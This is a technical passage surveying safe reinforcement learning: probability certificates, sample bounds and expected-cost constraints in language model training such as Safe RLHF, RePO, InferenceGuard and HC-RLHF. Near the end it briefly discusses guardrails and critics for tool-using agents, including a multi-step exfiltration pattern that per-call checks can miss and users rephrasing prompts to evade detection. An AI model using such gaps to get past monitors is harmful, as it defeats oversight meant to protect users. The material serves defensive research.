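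They also report that a shield built on estimated probabilities alone can violate the limit. In the edge example, an agent whose true risk of falling is 0.1 per trip has about a 6 per cent chance of falling at most five times in 100 trips, which would give an estimated risk of at most 0.05. Under a limit of 0.05, a shield that relied on that estimate alone would allow the short route in every run, although the true risk is twice the limit.

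### The Bellman distributional certificate

Lu and Yi apply the pessimistic backup to a harder constraint, a limit on the probability that a run's discounted cumulative cost exceeds a budget:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) > d\Big) \le \delta.$$

The main experiment supplies values for the formulas. A battery at one point of the IEEE 14-bus network, a standard test model of a power grid, can charge, discharge or stay idle. The cost measures how badly power lines are overloaded. There are 176 states and five actions, which make 880 state–action pairs, with $\gamma = 0.85$, $d = 0.30$ and $\delta = 0.15$.

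As in the budget recursion for overspending, the state has to include the remaining budget. That budget could take endlessly many values and the task never ends, so the certificate rounds both, always on the cautious side. It reserves a small part $\alpha$ of the budget for everything after step

$$H = \left\lceil \frac{\log\big(1/((1-\gamma)\alpha)\big)}{1-\gamma} \right\rceil.$$

With $\alpha = 0.005$, $H$ is 48, and discounting limits the total of later costs to at most 0.005. The remaining 0.295 is rounded down to 196 units of 0.0015, and each cost is rounded up to whole units. A cost of 0.1 uses 67 units at the first step and 14 units ten steps later, when discounting has reduced it to 0.0197.

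Any run that exceeds the real budget of 0.30 also exhausts the rounded one. The reserve and the rounding together can remove up to 0.077 from the budget, so a run that uses between 0.223 and 0.30 may count as a violation even though it stays within the real budget. The certificate may therefore reject a good policy that often ends just under the budget, even when the transition probabilities are known.

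For the confidence sets, Lu and Yi measure the distance between distributions by KL divergence. After $n$ samples of a state–action pair with observed frequencies $\hat P$, the set contains every distribution $p$ with

$$\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\log\frac{\hat P(s')}{p(s')} \le \kappa_n, \qquad \kappa_n = \frac{(d_0-1)\log(n+1) + \log(|S||A|/\zeta)}{n}.$$

Here $d_0$ is an upper limit on the number of possible next states, $|S||A|$ is the number of state–action pairs, and $\zeta$ is the permitted probability that any of the sets excludes the true distribution. With the divergence taken in this direction, a next state that never occurred has $\hat P(s') = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum, so $p$ can still give it some probability. In the battery problem, with $d_0 = 4$ and $\zeta = 0.05$, $\kappa_n$ is 0.031 after 1,000 samples. Even if all 1,000 led to the same next state, the set would allow a 3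 per cent chance of a different one, and the backup would assign that chance to the most dangerous of the other 175 states. After 5,000 samples, the allowed chance falls to 0.7 per cent.

The certificate $\bar q$ of a policy comes from the pessimistic backup over state, remaining budget and time. The backup starts at step $H$ with 1 where the budget is exhausted and 0 elsewhere. By the certified-safety proposition, with probability at least $1-\zeta$ over the samples, every policy with $\bar q \le \delta$ satisfies the original constraint. The proof uses backward induction from $H$, where the pessimistic and true values are equal. If the pessimistic values are at least the true ones at one step, the same holds at the step before, because the set of transition probabilities considered in the backup includes the true ones.

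The limit $\delta$ on the probability of exceeding the budget holds only if the samples were not misleading, and the probability that they were can be as high as $\zeta$. With $\zeta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.15$, the overall probability that a run exceeds the budget can therefore be as high as about 0.19. Reducing $\zeta$ to 0.001 would lower this bound to about 0.15, and after 5,000 samples it would increase $\kappa_n$ by only 11 per cent.

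### One data set for every policy

When a designer tests many policies separately and picks one with a low violation rate, that rate can understate the policy's true violation probability. For example, if 1,000 policies each had a true violation probability of 0.1 and were each tested 100 times, about 58 would show a rate of 0.05 or less by chance. Any of those 58 would have a true violation probability at least twice its test rate.

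Lu and Yi avoid this because their confidence statement is about the 880 transition distributions. If the confidence sets contain the true distributions, the certificates hold for all policies at once, including one the algorithm chose after seeing the data. Correcting for every deterministic policy in the battery problem would mean covering about $10^{123}$ policies, even without those that react to the remaining budget.

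Their algorithm samples every state–action pair equally often. Among the policies with $\bar q \le \delta - 3\rho/4$, it picks the one with the highest estimated return, where $\rho$ is a safety margin. If no policy passes, it returns "unresolved". The main theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\zeta$, it returns a safe policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of a reference policy, apart from any error in the planner. The reference is the best policy with a rounded violation probability of at most $\delta-\rho$. For a fixed $d_0$, and up to constants and logarithms, the total number of samples is the sum of two terms:

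$$N_{\text{return}} = \frac{|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}, \qquad N_{\text{safety}} = \frac{|S||A|}{\rho^2(1-\gamma)}.$$

The first term is for estimating the return and the second for certifying safety near the limit. For the battery problem with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, they are about 26 million and 59 million, or 85 million samples in total, ignoring constant factors. Halving $\rho$ quadruples the second term.

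The two powers of $1-\gamma$ differ because probabilities and returns are on different scales. An error in the predicted distribution of runs changes any probability by at most the size of that error, but it can change the return by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much. If $\varepsilon$ is a fixed fraction of the largest possible return, both terms grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The proof's condition on sample size has large constants. With the experiment's margin of 0.0035, it requires roughly ten billion samples per state–action pair, while the algorithm returned policies after 1,500. The safety guarantee holds for any number of samples, so this gap doesn't weaken it. With too little data, the certificates are larger and the algorithm returns no policy.

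Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound with the same expression, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. For the safety term, they construct a problem where one hidden action in each state is slightly safer than the others. With a horizon of 100 steps and $\rho = 0.001$, the safer action fails with probability 0.0025 per step and the others with probability 0.0038. Telling the two rates apart takes about 20,000 samples of an action, yet over 100 steps the difference is enough to break the limit.

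The return term has the same form as in unconstrained reinforcement learning. An earlier result by Yi, Lu and Wu (2025) needed $|S|/(1-\gamma)$ times as much data in this term, or about 1,200 times as much in the battery problem. Lu and Yi conclude that limiting a probability is computationally harder than limiting an average, but does not necessarily take more data.

### What the certificate assumes

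The theorem requires a simulator that the algorithm can start in any state with any action. On a physical robot, this would mean repeatedly placing it at the edge and letting it fall. The theorem's guarantee covers the final policy but does not limit violations during data collection. If the samples come from a simulator that differs from the real machine, the certificate applies only to the simulator.

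Each action must lead to only a few possible next states, because the number of samples required grows with $d_0$. A battery whose load can change to one of four levels meets this condition, but a drone in gusty wind does not. The rewards and costs must also be known.

Finally, the algorithm needs to find the best certified policy, and Lu and Yi treat the planner that does this as an oracle. They show that the task is NP-hard even when the transitions are known and deterministic, so the computational difficulty remains when there is nothing to estimate. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, where each item has a value and a weight and the total weight may not exceed a capacity. The agent passes the items in order and takes or skips each one, with value as reward, weight as cost and capacity as the cost budget. The remark by Thomas and colleagues about trivial safety does not contradict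 this result, because it refers to marked states, where no budget has to be divided.

### How the certificate performed

In the battery experiment, the planner had only 145 policies to compare, so it could check them all. With up to 1,000 samples per state–action pair, the algorithm returned no policy in any of 60 trials. With 1,500 samples it returned a policy in 59 of the 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best safe policy in all 60. All 599 policies it returned across the sample sizes met the rounded limit under the true transition probabilities.

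The comparison method kept the expected cost at or below $0.15\times 0.30 = 0.045$. This also guarantees the chance constraint by Markov's inequality, which uses the average cost to bound the probability of a large cost. The method returned no policy with 10,000 or fewer samples per pair. However, the expected-cost limit lowers the best achievable return only slightly, from 4.464 for the best safe policy to 4.455 for the best mixture under the limit.

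The difference was larger in a synthetic problem. In each of eight states, the agent chose between a safe action and a more rewarding one that was at least seven times as likely to lead to a bad state. The chance constraint allowed a cost above 0.5 in up to 13 per cent of runs. With eight million samples per pair, the certificate's policies earned 4.400 on average, close to the optimum of 4.404, while the expected-cost policies earned 3.908. The expected-cost limit permits far fewer visits to the bad state because an early visit incurs a cost of nearly 1, well above the 0.5 that counts as a violation. The certificate returned no policy with 1,000 samples per pair, and did so in only 30 of 150 trials with 2,000.

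Lu and Yi also describe a version that needs no model. It trains a randomised policy by policy gradient, freezes it, and then measures its violation rate in fresh runs. For a single constraint, the number of test runs is

$$M = \left\lceil \frac{2\log(2/\zeta)}{\rho^2} \right\rceil,$$

and the policy passes if the measured rate plus $\rho/2$ is at most $\delta$. With $\rho = 0.0035$ and $\zeta = 0.05$, this takes 602,267 runs. In the synthetic problem the measured rate was 0.1262, so the upper bound was 0.1279 and the policy passed the limit of 0.13. Its true rate was 0.1260.

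This test works for policies and systems of any complexity because it never uses the transition probabilities. It also produced about 76,000 violations, so it is suitable only in a simulator or where a violation does little harm. The training theorem gives a weaker guarantee, that training reaches a policy that small changes would improve little, and this policy may still fail the test. In the one training experiment that Lu and Yi report, the selected policy earned 4.295 after 168 million training runs, less than the best deterministic policy.

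### Continuous states

An agent cannot sample every state of a car or a drone, so to draw conclusions about unvisited states it has to assume that nearby states behave similarly. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from a set of states the designer knows to be safe and assumes a limit on how fast the safety measure can change with distance. If a robot is sure to have half a metre of clearance at one point, and the clearance changes by at most two metres per metre travelled, every point within a quarter of a metre is also clear. The agent adds such states to its safe set only if it can reach them from the set and get back.

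Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead sample whole models of the dynamics. They assume that the next state is

$$x_{t+1} = f^*(x_t,a_t) + w_t,$$

where $f^*$ is an unknown function and $w_t$ is Gaussian noise. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, describes which functions are plausible before any data. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ functions $f^1,\dots,f^M$ from it and clips each to the range that the data so far allow. A policy may run only if its expected cost $J_c$ satisfies

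$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \quad\text{for every } m.$$

SBSRL therefore averages over the noise but plans for the worst of the sampled functions. The small reduction $\Delta_\zeta$ allows for the distance $\zeta$ between the true function and the nearest sample. By the safety theorem, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy from the first episode to the last keeps its expected cost within $d$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error probability. The theorem does not directly limit the probability of a violation, but if the cost counts unsafe steps, a limit follows from Boole's inequality.

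At least one of the samples has to be close to the truth, which requires

$$M \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log\big(1-e^{-k}\big)}, \qquad k = d_x\Big(\tfrac12 B^2 + \phi(\zeta)\Big).$$

$B$ limits how far the true function can be from the designer's first guess, $d_x$ is the number of state variables, and $\phi$ grows as the required distance $\zeta$ shrinks. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $k = 10$, SBSRL needs 66,000 functions. If $k = 10$ corresponds to two state variables, six state variables would give $k = 30$ and require about 32 trillion functions. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer functions are enough in practice.

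The reduction $\Delta_\zeta$ is $\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2 C_{\max}/\sigma_w$, for episodes of $T$ steps, costs of at most $C_{\max}$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. Less noise makes the guarantee weaker because the next states predicted by two similar models overlap less. As the noise approaches zero, the required reduction grows without limit, so this theorem does not cover deterministic transitions. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, two state variables, 100 steps and costs of at most 1, keeping the reduction below 1 requires $\zeta$ to be below 0.000007.

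The theorem also assumes an initial policy that is safe for every function the designer considers possible. Starting from that policy, SBSRL requires each new policy to visit enough uncertain states, and it stops exploring when no safe policy can do so. A second theorem shows that exploration stops after finitely many episodes. The final policy is then nearly as good as any policy the agent could reach by gradual changes without leaving the safe set. The agent may miss a better policy if every path to that policy passes through unsafe ones.

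In two simulated swing-up tasks, with five random seeds each, SBSRL stayed within its limit throughout training and came close to the best return. A version that used only the average model violated the limit in both tasks. On a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round a pile of tyres, SBSRL improved on the initial policy and stayed safe in three runs. The car experiment used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, and the theorems don't apply to that ensemble.

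Other recent methods certify the system's trajectory or a region around it. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses conformal prediction to put error margins around a learned model, then checks whether the system is likely to stay in the safe region for a fixed number of steps. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) builds sets of states from data such that a controller can keep the system inside them with a given probability.

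*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses samples only to bound the risk incurred before the system reaches a target set, and relies on a robust invariance property to keep the system there forever. This avoids having to estimate a tiny risk that recurs at every step, but the guarantee holds only if the set is in fact robustly invariant.

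### Four kinds of guarantee

Theorems in this field differ in what they guarantee and when the guarantee applies. Some are asymptotic, such as the result in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026). Its algorithm runs in stages, each requiring more samples of every transition and smaller errors than the last. Other guarantees apply during training, before deployment or in the worst case. A robust shield combines two kinds, since its certificate is available before training and covers every training episode.

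| Guarantee | What must be known | What it promises | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic (RESPO, staged reachability learning) | Little about the probabilities, but the agent must keep sampling everything relevant | The policy approaches an optimum, which for RESPO may be only a local one | Stopping after a finite time, or networks that cannot represent the correct values |
| During training (Conservative Safety Critics, ProSh, SBSRL) | An accurate critic, or a good prior model and a safe first policy | Each policy stays within the limit, up to any error terms | Critic errors, a wrong prior, or too few sampled models |
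| Certified before deployment (Lu and Yi's certificate, robust shield, fresh test runs) | Samples of every relevant state and action, or many runs of the final policy | With stated confidence, the violation probability is below the limit | Dynamics that change after sampling, or a simulator that differs from the real system |
| Worst-case (SMBPO, planning for bounded disturbances) | A set that contains every possible next state | No violation from states where a safe action exists | An outcome outside the set, or a small risk that no action can avoid |

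## Expected-cost constraints in language model training

Researchers also use constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) to train language models to avoid harmful answers. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the user's prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. A violation is a harmful answer. No sensor can detect one, so a second neural network, the cost model, scores how harmful each answer is.

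### Where the randomness lies

Transitions in plain text generation are deterministic, because appending a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The risk comes from the random choice of prompt and tokens. If the model always output its most likely token, each prompt would have one fixed answer, and the probability of a violation on that prompt would be 0 or 1. With sampling, the same prompt might get a harmful answer one time in ten.

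Deterministic transitions also let a program undo its actions, whereas the agent at the edge E can't undo a fall. The program can return to an earlier point in the text, try several continuations and show the user only the best one.

Transitions become stochastic when the model talks with a user or operates tools, because the same question can get different replies and the same web search can return different pages. *AgentBoundary* (2026) models a tool-using agent as a controlled process in which each tool call changes the environment and returns an observation, which may reveal only part of the new state. Some of these changes, such as those made by sending an email, are permanent.

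### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. People have to weigh both helpfulness and harmlessness in a single ranking, and the two often conflict. Refusing to answer, for example, is usually harmless but unhelpful.

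Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness in *Safe RLHF*, which they describe as the first work to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning. Their crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or harmful, then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

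The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings and the cost model $C$ from the harmlessness data. For two answers to the same prompt, where $y_w$ is the more harmful and $y_l$ the less harmful, the cost model minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so zero marks the boundary between harmful and safe.

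Ideally, every answer to every prompt $x$ would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0.$$

The expected cost is an average over prompts and sampled answers, and the designer chooses $d$. As in other CMDP methods, a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on harm and is adjusted during training. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjusted weight.

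Researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an open language model, and ran three rounds of data collection and training. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still led to harmful answers and added them to the data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, while helpfulness improved. Because people judged these answers, the result is evidence about harm itself and not only about the learned cost.

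Safe RLHF covers only conversations with a single prompt and answer. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the CMDP to interactions that continue indefinitely and proves that its algorithms converge to a global optimum. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses harm during training. It aims to keep every policy within the limits with high probability, including those the algorithm runs only to collect feedback.

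### How safe answers offset harmful ones

When a cost counts unsafe steps, a limit on its average also limits the probability of a violation. This does not hold for Safe RLHF because its costs can be negative. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two prompts. The answer to the first has a cost of −10 and the answer to the second has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, although the second prompt always gets a harmful answer. They call this offsetting of harmful answers by safe ones "safety compensation".

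If all safe answers cost −10 and all harmful ones 5, a limit of zero on the expected cost would allow harmful answers to two-thirds of prompts. Dai and colleagues introduced $d$ to control the probability of harmful answers, but it does so only loosely. With the same costs and $d = 5$, up to a third of answers can be harmful. If training lowered the cost of safe answers to −20, the same $d$ would allow up to 60 per cent of answers to be harmful.

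Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces the cost with $\max\{C(x,y), 0\}$, so that safe answers no longer offset harmful ones. The average in the two-prompt example is then 2.5, and it can be zero only if the model has no chance of giving a harmful answer to either prompt. In each training batch, the algorithm uses all answers to improve helpfulness, but only harmful ones to reduce cost. In one experiment, the initial model's average cost was already below the limit, though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average-cost limit made it no safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

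*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) averages the cost before applying a penalty, and penalises only the amount by which the average exceeds the limit. In the two-prompt example, the penalty is zero, so the harmful answer remains. The paper rejects a separate constraint on each answer because it would make optimisation brittle.

Even with a cost of 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, a prompt that makes up 1 per cent of traffic and always gets a harmful answer adds only 0.01 to the average cost. Anyone who discovers that prompt can use it repeatedly.

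### A budget during generation

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) limits the cost of each answer instead. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and searches for an answer whose total cost stays within a budget. It adds the remaining budget to the state, as some methods for controlling tail risk do.

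In the experiments, the search generates 128 candidate continuations of 32 tokens each. A critic takes the language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether each answer will finish within the budget and how helpful it will be. Candidates with a predicted chance of 0.5 or less of staying within the budget get a large penalty. The search keeps the best quarter of the candidates and extends them. If no candidate passes, it tries once more while avoiding the tokens that failed, then continues with the available candidates, even if none pass.

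The critic learns from complete answers by the original model, so it predicts what that model would do without the search. It may therefore reject a partial answer that the search could have completed safely.

Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy stays within the budget with probability one if exceeding it carries an infinite penalty and the policy's expected cost is finite. Any positive probability of an answer over the budget would make the expected cost infinite. The theorem doesn't cover a search with a finite number of candidates, a finite penalty and an imperfect critic. It also assumes that costs are never negative, so that the budget can only shrink. Most of the average costs in the experiments are negative, so the assumption holds there only if the budget calculation treats negative scores as zero.

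The table compares InferenceGuard with methods that combine reward and cost using a fixed multiplier. Beaver-7B-v3 is the model from the third round of Safe RLHF. The budget was 10.

| Base model | Method | Average cost | Answers within budget | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | No search | 1.33 | 29.47% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best of 500 answers, multiplier 5 | −1.27 | 52.17% | 145 |
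| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | −1.01 | 91.04% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | No search | −2.89 | 75.89% | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Beam search, multiplier 5 | −4.21 | 87.35% | 64 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard with critic | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

For both models, the method with the multiplier had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard but more answers over the budget. This is direct evidence that a method can have a low average cost and still produce many violations. On Alpaca, however, almost 9 per cent of InferenceGuard's answers also exceeded the budget, so the theorem's "almost surely" guarantee does not carry over to the program. The 100 per cent result for Beaver is impressive, but even 3,400 clean answers, one for each test prompt, would leave a failure rate of up to about 0.09 per cent plausible.

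### A test before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on average cost but test the trained model before releasing it. Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training it adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to the average, which makes the limit stricter and the model more likely to pass. It then measures the cost of the finished model's answers to the $m$ test prompts and computes an upper bound on the true average:

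$$U = \bar C + t\,\frac{s_C}{\sqrt m}.$$

$\bar C$ and $s_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured costs, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. For a limit of zero, the algorithm releases the model only if $U \le 0$. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

By the theorem, the probability that the algorithm releases a model whose average cost is above the limit is at most $\delta$. The theorem assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation for large samples, and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption can fail, for example if users rephrase requests to avoid detection.

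This guarantee still applies to the average cost. Suppose 55 per cent of a model's answers have a cost of −5 and the other 45 per cent, which are harmful, have a cost of 5. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 5. With 1,000 test answers and $\delta = 0.1$, $U$ is about −0.3, so the model passes even though 45 per cent of its answers are harmful.

In 30 trials with a small language model and $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never released a model with an average cost above the limit. If the trials were independent, this result would rule out a failure rate above 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, just under the promised 10 per cent. But the trials weren't independent, because they resampled the same data. Every candidate also passed the test, so the trials don't show whether it would reject an unsafe model.

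Chittepu and colleagues also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits between 0 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They ran each method only once at each limit.

### Errors in the learned cost

Both guarantees apply to the cost model's scores, which only approximate harm. Dai and colleagues' final cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, matched the crowdworkers' safety labels for 86 per cent of test answers. It agreed with them 70 per cent of the time on which of two answers was more harmful. The labels are also uncertain, because the crowdworkers often disagreed with one another.

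Suppose a cost model misjudges 14 per cent of harmful answers and 14 per cent of safe ones. If 53 per cent of the answers it screened were harmful, as in Alpaca's case, about 16 per cent of those it accepted as safe would still be harmful.

Optimisation can make this worse because choosing answers with low estimated costs favours those whose costs are underestimated, as with safety critics. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with learned models, concludes that satisfying a learned cost limit doesn't prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly or that the limit covered every relevant harm.

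InferenceGuard is vulnerable to this problem because the same cost model guides the search and scores the results. Its safety rates therefore measure how often answers stay within the budget according to that model. Low-cost answers can also be useless. One comparison method, which chose tokens mainly by their cost, kept 98.4 per cent of Beaver's answers within the budget, but its average reward was close to zero and some of its published answers are barely intelligible.

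HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons between answers, because Chittepu and colleagues left out the two loss terms that use safety labels. Adding 3 to every cost would leave the differences between answers, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't determine the cost at which answers become harmful, so an average cost below zero has no fixed meaning.

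Chittepu and colleagues obtained better evidence by using GPT-4, a separate language model, as an independent judge of answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer as more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, with 25 ties. This supports the claim that HC-RLHF is safer than Safe RLHF, but does not show how often either causes harm.

Many later methods change the optimisation but keep the learned reward and cost signals. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward and cost while the language model generates text, without changing its weights. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the cost model that Dai and colleagues released. A flaw in that cost model could therefore affect the results of several papers.

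### Critics for agents that use tools

When a language model acts through tools, its actions may cause harm several steps later. Few researchers have trained critics to predict this delayed harm.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a critic and a fallback policy together, much as Recovery RL does for robots. They point out that refusing to act can be unsafe, since an agent driving a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to steer. Their critic learns from simulated consequences such as collisions and bankruptcy instead of labels on text. In simulations of driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the critic detected danger more reliably than guardrails trained on such labels, with no loss in task performance. The same critic and fallback policy can protect different language models without access to their weights.

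However, the critic estimates a safety margin, not the probability of a violation. Because the margin is averaged over random outcomes, good outcomes can cancel bad ones. A purchase that usually leaves the user with plenty of money could therefore pass despite a one-in-ten chance of leaving them unable to cover their living costs.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) comes closer to estimating a probability. It summarises an agent's history by how much data the agent has seen, how powerful its tools have become and whether its actions can be reversed, then assigns a risk level. It predicts whether a violation will follow using a Markov chain with an absorbing violation state. In such a chain, the violation probability satisfies the same undiscounted Bellman equation as a safety critic. The prediction is accurate only if the risk level includes everything in the agent's history that affects what happens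 next.

*ToolSafe* (2026) instead evaluates each tool call before the agent executes it, checking whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a third-party attack and whether the call itself is safe. Checking each call separately can miss a series of actions that are harmless individually but harmful together, such as opening a confidential file, copying data from it and emailing the copy.

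Fewer violations don't prove that a critic predicts risk accurately. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) altered the predictions that guardrails gave to agents and found that the safety gains could persist. For instance, an agent might become more cautious after any warning, even an incorrect one.
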